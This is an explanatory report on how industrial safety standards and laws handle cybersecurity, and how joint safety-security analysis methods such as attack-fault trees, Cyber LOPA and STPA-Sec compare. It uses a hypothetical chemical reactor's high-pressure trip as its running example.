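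Small changes can also add up. Suppose two security updates, a year apart, each add 0.25 s to the response. Each fits within the original 0.4 s margin, so two engineers looking only at their own change could both approve it, but together the updates exceed the margin and bring the total to 2.1 s. *Change control*, the procedure for reviewing and recording modifications, should therefore compare each change with the plant as it is now. BSI's panel recommends checking the whole system specification, and updating the documents and informing the people concerned after every change to the configuration. Since February 2026, plant owners have also been able to seek certification for a control system already in operation, under ISASecure's *Automation and Control System Security Assurance (ACSSA) Certification* (2026). Its assessors can see the system's real configuration, which product testers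 can't.

If a measure fails the tests, the teams need a *trade-off analysis*. Since IEC TR 63069 apparently gives no method for this, the reactor's teams might simply compare their options:

| Option | Slowest response | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 1.6 s | An intruder can falsify the reading |
| Authentication with a 0.5 s retry | 2.1 s | The trip is too slow |
| Authentication, with a trip after 0.3 s without a valid message | 1.9 s | Jamming the link stops production |
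| Authentication with a 0.5 s retry, and valves that move in 0.8 s | 1.9 s | The company has to buy and evaluate new valves |
| No authentication, with the cable in a locked duct | 1.6 s | Anyone with a key to the duct can falsify the reading |

The second option is ruled out, and the first leaves the trip unprotected. The choice between the other three depends on how often the link fails, what a shutdown costs and who has the keys. The third and fourth options also have only 0.1 s to spare, which leaves almost no room for later changes.

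### Squair's question

The security team could not have drawn up that table alone. Matthew Squair raised the same difficulty in a January 2019 reply to Ladkin, when he asked how security engineers can know which countermeasures harm safety. He wrote that either IEC TR 63069 assumes countermeasures never harm safety, or somebody has to design the system so that they don't. That job would seem to fall to the security engineers, since the safety engineers can apparently ignore security.

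But they can't identify the harmful measures through security work alone. A security engineer can measure that the retry takes 0.5 s, but only the safety analysis shows that the limit is two seconds and that the trip already uses 1.6 s. The security engineer also needs to know which messages the trip depends on, what the controller does when one is missing, and which actions operators must be able to take in an emergency. All of this would fit on a page or two, which the safety team can write without estimating the chance of an attack. So Squair's question doesn't rule out the layered separation, provided that the safety team hands over these facts before the security team chooses its countermeasures.

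A list like this covers only the interactions that the safety team thought of. It might leave out, for example, that the sensor's messages share a switch with the alarm system, so the safety engineers also need to review the finished security design. BSI's panel recommends that the two groups review and comment on each other's work and that both join the project early, at the same time.

### Who resolves the conflicts?

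Manufacturers face Squair's question too, because they keep issuing security updates for products they have sold. Many have a *product security incident response team* (PSIRT), which handles vulnerabilities in those products, and a separate team for functional safety. In *Resolving Conflicts Between PSIRT and Safety Teams*, Tahara, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) argue that IEC TR 63069 recommends coordination but doesn't adequately show how to do it, and they propose a procedure.

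The two teams continue to work separately under their own standards. When a conflict arises, for instance because encryption slows a product down, they immediately take it to a shared forum. There they explain their concerns and turn them into proposals that both sides understand. They then combine these proposals with the company's existing records and guidelines and test the result. The solution goes into a common library for use in later conflicts. Senior management has to give safety and security equal weight, and middle managers act as coordinators. A company can begin with a small task force that assesses both kinds of risk together, then extend its safety or quality department to cover security, and finally set up a permanent group that reports directly to management.

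To evaluate the proposal, the researchers questioned seven people at five large Japanese suppliers in January 2025, mostly in online interviews of 60 to 90 minutes. Five worked in security, one led a safety team and one was a developer. None of the companies tried the procedure, so the study provides evidence about the problem but hardly any about whether the procedure works.

The answers do help explain why conflicts persist. Security work tends to start only after a product's functional requirements are settled. One company said the safety side was hard to change after delivery because changes meant expensive retesting for certification, which gives a supplier a strong reason to postpone patches. Another wanted to encrypt its communications but couldn't risk even a momentary stop, so it looked for a compromise that used hashing to protect the messages' integrity. A hash is a short value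 calculated from the message. Without a secret key, it has the same weakness as a CRC. Most respondents said their companies had almost nobody who understood both fields well enough to mediate.

Some companies reported few conflicts, but Tahara and colleagues don't take this as a sign of good coordination. One respondent found it difficult to argue once somebody had raised a safety risk. Where the teams assess risks separately, a conflict may go unnoticed. This is a weakness in the proposal, because its forum meets only after somebody has noticed a conflict. The joint risk assessment in the first stage is probably the most useful part, since it brings the teams together before either has noticed one.

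## What do current safety standards and laws require?

IEC TR 63069 only gives guidance, so a company that never sets up such a forum doesn't violate it. The company's duties come from the law and from the safety standards it claims to follow. In IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, and much of the argument about security in IEC 61508 has been over which word to use.

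### IEC 61508:2010

*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* collects the few clauses on security in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. Clause 7.4.2.3 requires engineers to determine the hazards in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they find such action reasonably foreseeable, they should carry out a security threats analysis. Under clause 7.5.2.2, they should then analyse the vulnerabilities and specify security requirements.

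The reactor company therefore has to consider whether somebody might deliberately rewrite the safety controller's program. After the attack on Petro Rabigh, it could hardly claim that such tampering is unforeseeable. But it could skip both recommended analyses and still meet every requirement in the two clauses.

The rest of the standard covers security even less. Part 2, on hardware and systems, doesn't mention it. Part 3, on software, requires a supplier's safety manual to give details of any security measures against listed threats, but doesn't require the supplier to take any such measures.

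None of these clauses contains an instruction to assume that countermeasures are effective. But calculating a PFD from hardware failure rates has much the same effect, because it leaves out attacks.

### Two proposals for the third edition

The IEC invited comments on the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 in 2017 and received more than 250, some of which called its treatment of security inadequate. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508* (Ladkin, 2019) describes how a task group of about 15 people then split over two incompatible proposals. Ladkin's own proposal would have made a security analysis mandatory during the hazard and risk analysis. It would also have required companies to write security requirements for the vulnerabilities they found, fulfil them and document the work. Ladkin called this minimal because it left the methods to other publications. The rival proposal would have removed security from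 the standard altogether.

Supporters of removal compared security with electrical safety, which IEC 61508 leaves to other standards. The analogy is weak because an intruder who rewrites a safety controller's program changes its probability of failure on demand (PFD), and IEC 61508 exists to make such figures trustworthy. A controller that gives a technician an electric shock is dangerous, but its trip may still have a PFD of 5×10⁻³. Another standard can describe how to analyse the security threat, as IEC 62443 does, but the safety engineers still need the results of that analysis.

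Ladkin also wanted to change Part 3. Software for a SIL 3 function must have a "systematic capability" of 3, a grade that shows it is suitable for a function at that level. In *Cybersecurity for safety in IEC 61508-3* (2019), Ladkin points out that software may no longer deserve its grade once someone exploits a vulnerability in it. He proposed that assessors check whether software would achieve *and maintain* its capability despite its vulnerabilities. This would have departed further from layered separation than his change to the hazard analysis, because assessors could no longer have graded software on the assumption that the protection around it always worked. The requirements take up about 40 pages, and his changes to them ran to about 15. One of the first two people to comment thought the proposal was pointless, and the other thought it could be shorter.

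Ladkin reduced his part in the revision in December 2019 because he was unhappy with how the teams had handled the issue. When the IEC circulated a full draft in 2022, he told the mailing list that security was "essentially completely left out". In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, Ladkin (2022) blames large companies manoeuvring over liability and engineers with only superficial knowledge of the subject. He had also heard a senior safety engineer at a very large company claim that nobody could do anything effective about Triton. That claim seems wrong, because somebody could have turned the key switch at Petro Rabigh.

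### What the third edition requires

The next draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), does require engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during the hazard and risk analysis, for all relevant phases of the system's life. National committees voted on this draft between February and May 2025. It sets no other requirements on malevolent action. It refers readers to IEC 62443 and the ISO/IEC 27000 series for security, and to IEC TR 63069 for coordination.

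This is a compromise between the two proposals. Hazard analysts have to consider attackers, but after that the standard leaves attacks to security specialists and their standards, much as layered separation does.

The scope clause in the public-comment draft of BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* calls it "essential" to take protective measures in every relevant phase if a security assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable risk. But this wording does not create a requirement, which would need "shall", and a later item in the same clause excludes precautions against unauthorised persons.

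The IEC (2026) catalogue summary of the final text still includes the limit to the hazard and risk analysis and the reference to IEC TR 63069. It omits the sentence about essential measures, though the full text may include it. The exact wording of the new clause 7.4.2.3, which determines whether a threat analysis is now mandatory, is not public. Because the summary applies the limit to the whole series, the rule about security measures in software safety manuals may have been removed.

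The last vote on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, and in mid-November the catalogue still listed the edition as in development. IEC's entry for Part 2 lists the same status and has nearly the same wording on security. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a page from a British industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The 2010 edition remains current until the new one is published.

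The 2025 draft of the third edition also limits how IEC 61508 applies to AI software, which it sorts into three technology classes. The standard applies directly to class I, and to class II only together with the extra requirements of a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the draft contains only a note that safety integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs the software.

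### The security risk assessment in IEC 61511

A process plant like the reactor would normally follow IEC 61511, which its committee derived from IEC 61508. The set of standards on sale from IEC (2026) in February still contained the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment. This edition is stricter than IEC 61508, because clause 8.2.4 makes a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system mandatory. The assessment has to produce six results:

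| Required result | Possible entry for the reactor |
|---|---|
| The devices covered | The safety controller, sensor and valves, the ordinary control system and the engineering workstation |
| The threats that could exploit vulnerabilities, including human error | A dismissed contractor rewrites the program, or a technician loads the wrong version |
| The consequences and their likelihood | The trip fails while the cooling is off, which is unlikely but could kill people |
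| The phases of the system's life considered | Design, installation, operation and the yearly shutdown |
| Any further risk reduction needed | A relief valve |
| The measures taken against the threats | Authentication at the workstation and a locked duct for the sensor cable |

Clause 11.2.12 then requires the design to have the "necessary resilience" against the identified risks. Another clause requires a documented procedure, with measures such as authentication, for enabling or disabling write access.

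These results would give a safety assessor much of what Peter Bishop found missing when security recommendations were secret, and would supply most of the conditions in the reactor's safety record. But the required resilience covers only identified risks, and the clause gives no way to test whether the list of risks is complete or the resilience is sufficient. Ladkin adds that the standard requires access control without explaining who should have access. He does not give a detailed comparison, but he thinks neither IEC 61508 nor IEC 61511 would have removed the weaknesses that the research institute Chatham House found at nuclear plants in 2015, such as operators charging their phones from USB ports in the control room.

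IEC 61511 is more exact about accidents than about attacks. Clause 8.2.2 forbids analysts from assuming that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 0.088 times a year. The reactor's 0.1 demands a year just satisfies this limit, if control failures make the cooling falter. The standard sets no such limit for attacks. Clause 8.2.4 requires a likelihood, but an optimistic company can write "very unlikely" without contradicting any figure in the standard.

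### Finding the scenarios an attacker could cause

Ed Marszal, who has worked on the American committee for safety instrumented systems since 1994, explains one way to meet clause 8.2.4 in a podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis. For each accident scenario in its existing hazard study, the team checks whether an attacker could cause the initial failure over a network, and then whether the same attacker could defeat every safeguard.

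The combined attack on the reactor would do both, but a relief valve would stop it. Without a relief valve, the team either adds a physical safeguard or sets a security level according to the consequences. Marszal suggests SL 2 for a minor injury and SL 3 or 4 for several deaths. The team does not have to estimate how often attacks occur or convert a SIL into an SL.

He also considers it essential to assess the safety and control systems together, although IEC 61511 lets a company assess as little as one safety function. He argues that an attack on the safety system alone generally achieves "a whole lot of nothing". The reactor's figures support assessing the systems together, but his wording is too strong, since disabling the trip alone still tripled the rupture frequency.

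Marszal co-wrote the book on this method and his company sells software for hazard studies, so he is not a neutral judge. The method's main weakness is that it starts from scenarios somebody has already written down. Bassett (2025) warns in *Established Standards Help Secure the Functional Safety Lifecycle* that attacks can cause several hazards at once and lead to consequences that a traditional analysis missed. For example, the reactor's relief valve might be too small to handle a cooling failure and an open feed valve at the same time.

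### ISA's integrated life cycle

A note in IEC 61511 refers readers to ISA-TR84.00.09, a technical report from the International Society of Automation, for guidance on clause 8.2.4. The current edition, *Cybersecurity Related to the Safety Lifecycle*, came out in March 2024, and a second part was still in development in October 2025. The report sets no requirements. Unlike IEC TR 63069, it starts from the safety life cycle and adds security work at every stage, from the first project scope to the plant's closure.

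According to Bassett's summary, the hazard analysis should include cyber risk, and companies should carry out a security assessment alongside the safety assessment at five points:

- after the risk assessment and the choice of countermeasures
- after detailed design
- after installation and before start-up
- after some experience of operation
- after modifications and before decommissioning

Automation World's *Cybersecurity Guidance for Industrial Safety Systems* explains that attacks are included in the hazard analysis because a vulnerability may cause a *common mode failure*, in which one cause defeats several protections at once.

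The general safety standard will refer engineers to a guide based on separate safety and security work, while the standard for process plants refers them to one based on a shared life cycle. The reactor company could follow both. Its safety and security teams would look for attacks together in the hazard analysis, and its safety engineers would later calculate a probability of failure on demand (PFD) that holds only if the countermeasures are effective. The paired assessments would then check at planned points whether they are.

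### Machinery and nuclear plants

For machines, the IEC published a technical specification in February 2023, replacing a technical report from 2019. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023) identifies the parts of IEC 62443 that matter to a machine's safety-related control system. It covers how each of the seven basic requirements, from authentication to availability of resources, might influence that system. This ties security more closely to the safety engineer's work than layered separation does, because the analysis starts from an attack's effect on the safety function.

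It also addresses countermeasures that become less effective over time. One clause covers their verification and maintenance, and an annex lists events that should trigger a new security risk assessment. Another annex describes the information that the device supplier, machine manufacturer, integrator and user need to pass to one another.

The specification excludes deliberate tampering with hardware, such as rewiring or swapping components. For example, if a press has a light curtain that stops it when a hand comes too close, the specification covers someone disabling the curtain through the network but not someone disabling it with a piece of wire. Other machinery standards cover physical manipulation as foreseeable misuse, but a manufacturer that relied on the specification alone could overlook physical sabotage.

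Nuclear plants have a full international standard for coordinating safety and security. IEC (2019) describes the amended edition of IEC 62859 as setting requirements for fitting security into control systems "fundamentally tailored for safety", avoiding conflicts between the two and finding measures that help both. Security has to fit the architecture that safety determines. This nearly reverses the literal order in IEC TR 63069, where security protection comes first. According to the Estonian standards body's listing of the European edition (EVS, 2020), the standard defines cybersecurity as dealing with malicious acts by digital means, so it doesn't cover an intruder with a wire either.

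The withdrawn IEC PAS 63325 would have set similar requirements for industrial plants in general. It put the hazard analysis and the threat assessment in the same subclause, followed by subclauses on risk criteria and resolving conflicts, and it had rules for managing change. A *publicly available specification* (PAS) lasts two years, and the IEC can extend it only once, by up to two more. The committee must then convert it into another kind of document or withdraw it. The IEC published this one in December 2020, so it reached the four-year limit in December 2024. The committee didn't convert it, but its withdrawal is not evidence that anybody rejected its contents.

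### When the law makes it binding

Standards can become legally binding, which can cause problems when a new edition appears. Ladkin describes how one German law made particular editions of the railway safety standards binding, while another required the state of the art as defined by current standards. Once a newer edition appeared, a company had to follow both editions. A plant whose permit or contract names IEC 61508:2010 could face a similar problem in 2027.

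The European Union wrote security into product law with the Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023. Under the adopted text, the regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Its section on protection against corruption requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption. Connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazardous situation, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in the critical software. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to cause a hazardous situation.

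The regulation addresses accidents and attacks in the same safety requirement. A manufacturer can still divide the work between two teams, but can't meet the requirement by assuming that the buyer's network will be secure. The regulation covers machines rather than whole chemical processes, so at the reactor it might apply to a new motor-driven mixer but not to the plant's overall safety case.

The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products with digital elements, which would include a new safety controller. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027 under the adopted text. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and handle new ones throughout a support period. This period is normally at least five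 years and has to reflect how long people are likely to use the product. Controllers on the market before December 2027 are exempt from most of these duties unless somebody substantially modifies them. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, also exempt products in industrial settings from the automatic update requirement, because such updates can interfere with operations.

This should help the reactor company obtain repairs, but it doesn't require anyone to install them or check the trip's response time afterwards. Oliveira quotes a recital in an older EU law, the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, that encourages manufacturers to design products so that "the occurrence of cyberattacks is presumed" and their impact is minimised. The recital isn't binding, but a safety engineer who assumes that countermeasures are effective starts from nearly the opposite position.

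In March 2017, the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at industrial plants in Britain, issued its guidance OG-0086 on the security of industrial control systems. Ladkin contrasts it with the two IEC standards and calls it very specific, because it tells users how to deal with vulnerabilities in particular devices. BSI's panel still listed it as useful in 2025. The guidance is written for the regulator's inspectors and isn't law. The legal duty comes from general safety legislation, which requires employers to control risks so far as is reasonably practicable. A company that departs from the guidance would therefore need to show an inspector that its own measures control the risk just as well.

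The requirements and advice differ as follows at the point where safety and security meet:

| Document | Force | What it requires or advises |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508:2010 | International standard | Consider malevolent action when identifying hazards; threat and vulnerability analyses are only recommended |
| IEC 61508, third edition | International standard, expected in early 2027 | Consider malevolent action in the hazard and risk analysis; for coordination, see IEC TR 63069 |
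| IEC 61511:2016 | International standard | Assess the security risks to the safety instrumented system and design it to be resilient against them |
| ISA-TR84.00.09-2024 | Guidance | Include cyber risk in the hazard analysis and pair security assessments with safety assessments |
| IEC TS 63074:2023 | Technical specification | Consider how security threats could affect a machine's safety-related control system, excluding hardware tampering |
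| IEC 62859 | International standard for nuclear plants | Fit security into an architecture designed for safety and avoid conflicts |
| IEC PAS 63325:2020 | Withdrawn in January 2025 | Coordinate the two risk assessments, resolve conflicts and manage changes |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law, applies from 20 January 2027 | Protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption |
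| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Law, mostly applies from 11 December 2027 | Assess the security risks of digital products and handle vulnerabilities during the support period |
| OG-0086 | British regulator's guidance | Protect industrial control systems with specific security measures, or show that other measures control the risk |

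## How does joint analysis of safety and security differ, and does it work better?

The standards leave companies a good deal of freedom over how closely their safety and security teams work together. At the reactor, there are three main possibilities:

| Arrangement | How the company analyses the high-pressure trip |
|---|---|
| Separate work | The safety team calculates how often the trip fails by accident, the security team protects the controller, and neither uses the other's analysis |
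| Coordinated work | Each team keeps its own analysis, but they exchange particular facts at agreed points, such as the two-second limit and the list of threats |
| Joint analysis | Both teams build one analysis, in which a stuck valve and a rewritten program are two causes of the same rupture |

The first principle of IEC TR 63069, read alone, would allow separate work, since the safety team only has to assume that security is effective. Clauses 6 and 7 are closer to coordinated work, since they bring the two teams together over conflicts and the higher-level risk assessment. The IEC's table of contents also lists a subclause of clause 6 on "managing security related safety aspects". The teams therefore work together at some points, but they have no shared model of how the reactor could rupture. IEC's withdrawn PAS 63325 similarly coordinated the existing life cycles and did not create a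 new one.

Completely separate safety and security teams would have nowhere to resolve contradictory requirements, as Ladkin objected, so in practice the choice is between coordinated work and joint analysis.

A company can manage safety and security in one life cycle without analyzing them jointly. Walkington and Sugavanam (2019) recommend in *Developing a Combined Lifecycle Management Approach for Both Functional Safety and Security* that companies manage IEC 61511 and IEC 62443 together, with common audits and schedules. Their main practical reason is that engineers have to settle both sets of requirements before they design the system, because protection is hard to add later. They also note that safety risk may be quantified, while security risk rests on qualitative measures, so a company could follow their advice and still do two different calculations.

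### One tree for accidents and attacks

Fault trees and attack trees both use AND gates, where every cause below has to occur, and OR gates, where one is enough. An *attack-fault tree* puts both kinds of cause under one top event. A simplified tree for the reactor, without a relief valve, looks like this:

- The reactor ruptures if the pressure reaches the alarm point AND the trip fails.
  - The pressure reaches the alarm point if the cooling falters by accident OR an intruder stops it.
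    - To stop the cooling, the intruder has to get into the control network AND take over the ordinary control system.
  - The trip fails if the sensor, the controller or a valve breaks down OR an intruder disables it.
    - To disable the trip, the intruder has to get into the control network AND log in to the engineering workstation AND load a new program.

Analysts then look for *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events that cause the rupture. One set is a cooling fault and a stuck valve, which the safety team would find by itself. Another is an intruder stopping the cooling while a valve happens to be stuck, and either team might leave that one to the other.

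When the intruder causes everything, entry to the control network appears in both branches. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance of getting in during a given year, and from there a 50% chance of stopping the cooling and a separate 50% chance of disabling the trip. If the analysts draw the entry as one shared event, the chance of both is:

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5×10⁻³

If analysts draw a shared cause as two independent events, they get (0.01 × 0.5)² = 2.5×10⁻⁵, which is a hundred times too low. A joint tree can expose the shared cause only if somebody notices that it is shared.

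Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues point out in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (2021) that fault trees and attack trees also treat OR gates differently. Suppose an intruder could enter with a stolen password, which works 30% of the time, or through an infected laptop, which works 20% of the time. A fault tree combines the two into 44%, the chance that at least one works. An attack tree uses 30%, the chance that the attacker's best route works. Anyone who merges the trees has to decide which rule applies at each OR gate.

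More elaborate versions add *sequential* AND gates for events that must happen in order. For example, an intruder has to disable the trip before the pressure reaches the alarm point. These versions also give each step a cost, a duration and a required skill. The company could then estimate what an attacker with a certain budget might achieve, which may be easier than estimating how often one will attack.

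Conflicts between safety and security are harder to show in a tree. Authenticating the sensor's messages prevents false readings but can delay the trip. A tree can show this with a NOT gate, which plain combinations of fault and attack trees lack. In such a tree, "authentication is on" leads to a late trip under heavy load, and "authentication is not on" leads to a false reading. The analysts would see that neither setting avoids a rupture and that the design has to change. Kolb and colleagues examined fourteen joint modelling methods, and none had introduced a new construct for such conflicts or a new measure of the trade-off. They conclude that the interaction between safety and security is "still ill-understood".

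### Adding attacks to the reliability calculation

When layers of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates an accident rate above the tolerable limit, the gap between the two determines the probability of failure on demand (PFD) required of a new safety function. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) extends this calculation to cyberattacks.

The ordinary control system and the safety controller often share a data link, so they are not independent safeguards against an intruder, who can reach the safety controller in two ways. Let *a* be the chance that a direct attack on it succeeds, and *b* the chance that an intruder who has taken over the control system gets across the link. In simplified notation, the safety function has to satisfy:

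PFD ≤ (T − g₁a − g₂b(1 − a)) / ((g₃ − g₂b)(1 − a))

T is the tolerable frequency of the accident. g₃ is how many times a year a dangerous situation would get past every other safeguard, and g₁ and g₂ convert the two attack probabilities into accidents per year. g₁, g₂ and g₃ all depend on how often things go wrong at the plant, how reliable its other safeguards are and how well it protects the control system.

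The numerator is the part of the tolerable frequency left for accidental failures of the safety function after subtracting the part due to attacks. If *a* and *b* are both zero, the limit is T/g₃, which is close to the result of ordinary LOPA.

The case study uses a control system at Qatar University connected to a simulated reactor. An overflow could kill two or more people, and the tolerable frequency is one in a million years. Ordinary control failures occur once in ten years and attacks once in a hundred. A dike around the reactor fails to contain one overflow in 100, and staff fail to isolate the reactor by hand one time in ten. With these and a few other inputs, the formula becomes:

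PFD ≤ (1 − 149a − 7.6b(1 − a)) / ((117 − 7.6b)(1 − a))

| Calculation | *a* | *b* | Required risk reduction | Required PFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LOPA | – | – | 113 | 8.8×10⁻³ |
| Cyber LOPA, perfectly protected safety controller | 0 | 0 | 117 | 8.6×10⁻³ |
| Cyber LOPA, initial target | 0.003 | 0.0426 | 500 | 2.0×10⁻³ |
| Cyber LOPA, after a security assessment of the design | 0.004 | 0.03 | about 650 | 1.5×10⁻³ |

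All four results are in the SIL 2 band, but the last is nearly six times as demanding as the first. At the initial target, attacks use up about 77% of the tolerable frequency. Tantawy and colleagues then suppose the engineers produce a design with a risk reduction of 600. It meets the initial target but fails after the security assessment, so the engineers have to improve either the safety function or its protection. The design and its attack probabilities are assumptions for illustration.

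The formula is very sensitive to those assumptions. With *b* at 0.0426, raising *a* from 0.003 to 0.004 increases the required risk reduction from 500 to about 1,400, which is SIL 3. At 0.005 the numerator is negative, so no safety function could be reliable enough. Tantawy and colleagues say that *a* must be accurate to about 0.001 for the result to stay in the right SIL, and that accuracy matters even more near the limit. Yet many of the probabilities in their attack trees are round numbers such as 0.1 and 0.5, based on their own penetration tests and a public database of vulnerabilities. They acknowledge that researchers dispute such estimates and that nobody can accurately estimate how often outsiders will attack.

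The calculation also assumes that staff are as likely to isolate the reactor during an attack as during an accident. Staff may not know they need to isolate it if the intruder has falsified their screens.

The limit on *a* is more useful than the PFD because it shows that a company can't make up for poor security by buying better valves. If *a* exceeds about 0.0067, no safety function is reliable enough, even with a perfectly protected link. The exact value is doubtful, but the invented reactor showed the same pattern: making the trip ten times as reliable hardly reduced the danger from a combined attack.

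### Starting from unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) needs no probabilities. It treats accidents as failures of control and doesn't assume that any component has broken. The analysts define the losses they want to prevent and draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what controls each part of the plant and what feedback they get. They then look for *unsafe control actions*. An action can be unsafe because it is missing, happens when it shouldn't, comes at the wrong time or lasts the wrong length of time. STPA-Sec extends the method to security by also asking how an attacker could cause each unsafe action.

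At the reactor, the engineer controls the safety controller's program through the workstation, the controller moves the valves, and the sensor reports the pressure. The operators manage the feed and the cooling through the ordinary control system. Part of the analysis might look like this:

| Unsafe control action | Possible accident | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| The safety controller doesn't shut the feed at the alarm point | The sensor sticks at a normal reading | An intruder falsifies the reading |
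| The safety controller shuts the feed too late | Heavy traffic forces the sensor to authenticate again | An intruder floods the network |
| The safety controller closes the vent before the pressure has fallen | A loose connection makes the pressure look normal | An intruder sends a reset command |
| The ordinary control system opens the feed while the cooling is off | An operator enters the wrong setting | An intruder changes the setting |
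| The workstation changes the program while the reactor is running | An engineer connects to the wrong controller | An intruder uses a stolen password |

The analysts turn each row into a *constraint*, such as "the feed valve must shut within two seconds of the alarm point, whatever the load on the network". The constraint applies to both accidents and attacks, and the security team can test a new countermeasure against it. The analysts can also find that authentication may delay the trip even though the sensor, the network and the controller all work as designed.

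The method requires experts to find the causes by hand, and Kolb and colleagues noted that nobody had automated this work. It also doesn't produce a PFD, so the company would still need the ordinary calculation to claim SIL 2.

Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*, add that STPA is difficult to apply to large systems, depends heavily on the analysts' training, and gives them no explicit guidance on malicious adversaries. They also say that, in practice, people who use STPA may assume that safety controls are effective. A team could therefore carry out a joint analysis and still make much the same assumption as the one in IEC TR 63069.

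### Discounting safeguards that an attacker can reach

Wright and colleagues, most of whom work at Idaho National Laboratory, examined how six established hazard analysis methods could take account of attacks. They think the methods mostly go wrong after analysts have identified a dangerous deviation. Analysts often discard scenarios that require several independent failures because such a coincidence is very unlikely, but an attacker can cause those failures together. Wright and colleagues therefore want analysts to judge attacks by their plausibility, and to give "no or low credit" to any safeguard that an attacker could reach directly or indirectly through a digital connection. They would keep ordinary failure probabilities only for safeguards that an attacker could not reach.

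At the reactor, suppose the operators miss one alarm in ten, the trip fails once in 200 demands and the relief valve fails once in 100. If the cooling falters by accident, the chance of a rupture is:

0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 5×10⁻⁶, or 1 in 200,000

If an intruder causes the overpressure, the analysis ignores the alarm and the trip. It counts only the relief valve, which leaves a 1 in 100 chance of a fatal rupture. The company has to decide whether that chance is acceptable in a plausible attack, but it doesn't have to estimate how often intruders will try. The rule is deliberately pessimistic, because it treats a carefully protected controller like an unprotected one, but that makes it hard to abuse.

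Wright and colleagues also suggest changes to individual methods. In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "none" to each flow in the plant. Their version would include flows of information. Applying "less" to the pressure reading would make the team consider what happens if the controller receives a value below the true one, whether because of a worn sensor or an intruder.

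They compared the six methods with the laboratory's own twelve principles of "cyber-informed engineering". STPA covered seven principles and the others five or six. None covered the security of suppliers or the organisation's culture. These scores measure how much each method overlaps with the laboratory's approach, not how many dangerous attacks its users find. Wright and colleagues describe their proposals as a framework and don't offer a finished method.

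### Separate arguments with explicit links

In *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)*, Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly (2020) propose a middle position in which safety and security specialists keep their own methods and arguments that the system is acceptable, but exchange specified information at *synchronisation points* throughout the system's life.

Johnson and colleagues object to combining safety and security risks in one number. Safety engineers are cautious about risk, while security specialists weigh it more strategically against possible benefits. Safety arguments also must stay valid longer than security arguments. Some measures help one and harm the other. For example, a second pressure sensor makes the reactor's trip more reliable but gives an intruder another device to attack.

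The framework's technical model records how conditions in safety affect security and vice versa. Specialists in the two fields agree on a common vocabulary, do their analyses separately, link the results and pass on the effects of any change. A second model covers reasons to doubt the links, for example that the people who made them weren't competent or that nobody has the authority to resolve a conflict.

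To demonstrate the technical model, Johnson and colleagues took 27 software design requirements from IEC 61508 and 21 security requirements from Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. They sorted the requirements into seven types and linked those of the same type. For example, they linked the safety requirement for a guaranteed maximum response time to the security requirement for resource allocation. They then built a *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram used to calculate how evidence about one event changes the probability of others. If a user reports a violation of one class of security requirements, the network estimates the chance that the system now violates safety requirements on timing, failure behaviour or communication.

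At the reactor, a security specialist could report that network capacity is no longer protected. The safety engineer would then know that the two-second limit might be at risk, without knowing how the flaw works. This would help the safety assessors Peter Bishop described, who weren't allowed to see security recommendations.

The result depends on the links, which the researchers chose using their own judgement. They linked individual requirements rather than complete safety and security arguments, and acknowledge that they haven't evaluated the framework in a full industrial application. Still, the framework describes coordinated work much more specifically than IEC TR 63069, which calls for consensus. It also allows joint methods, since the two teams could draw a combined tree at one of the synchronisation points.

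### Does joint analysis find more?

A fair test would give the same plant to several pairs of teams, some working jointly and some separately. The organisers could hide a few known conflicts in the design, such as the authentication delay, then count the hazards each pair found, the conflicts it caught and the hours it spent. There is very little evidence of this kind. Tantawy and colleagues compare two calculations for the same reactor, which shows that including attacks changes the required PFD but not that the new figure is more accurate. Walkington and Sugavanam, who work for the control system supplier ABB, expect a combined life cycle to improve cost and effectiveness, but they base this on the similarity of the two standards, not on measured savings.

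Kolb and colleagues wanted to compare joint methods on industrial case studies but found no large joint case studies in the literature up to 2020. The largest tree had 24 gates and described an oil pipeline, and the STPA examples had six and ten components. The simplified reactor tree already has five gates for a single safety function. Large case studies exist for safety and for security separately, so a general shortage of research does not fully explain the lack of joint ones.

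An earlier survey, *Model-driven Engineering of Safety and Security Systems* (Mashkoor, Egyed and Wille, 2020), had similar findings. It reviewed 95 publications from 1992 to 2018 and found many methods, none of which clearly stood out. Only four publications covered every stage of development, and the approaches in three of those weren't tried in any application. Work on software support continues, for instance on the SAFT-GT toolchain in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026).

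The case for joint analysis therefore rests mainly on argument and examples. The first shutdown at Petro Rabigh shows what can happen when an investigation leaves out security, but coordinated work would also have brought in security specialists. Similarly, a joint team might find the reactor's authentication delay sooner, but a security team with a written list of time limits could find it too.

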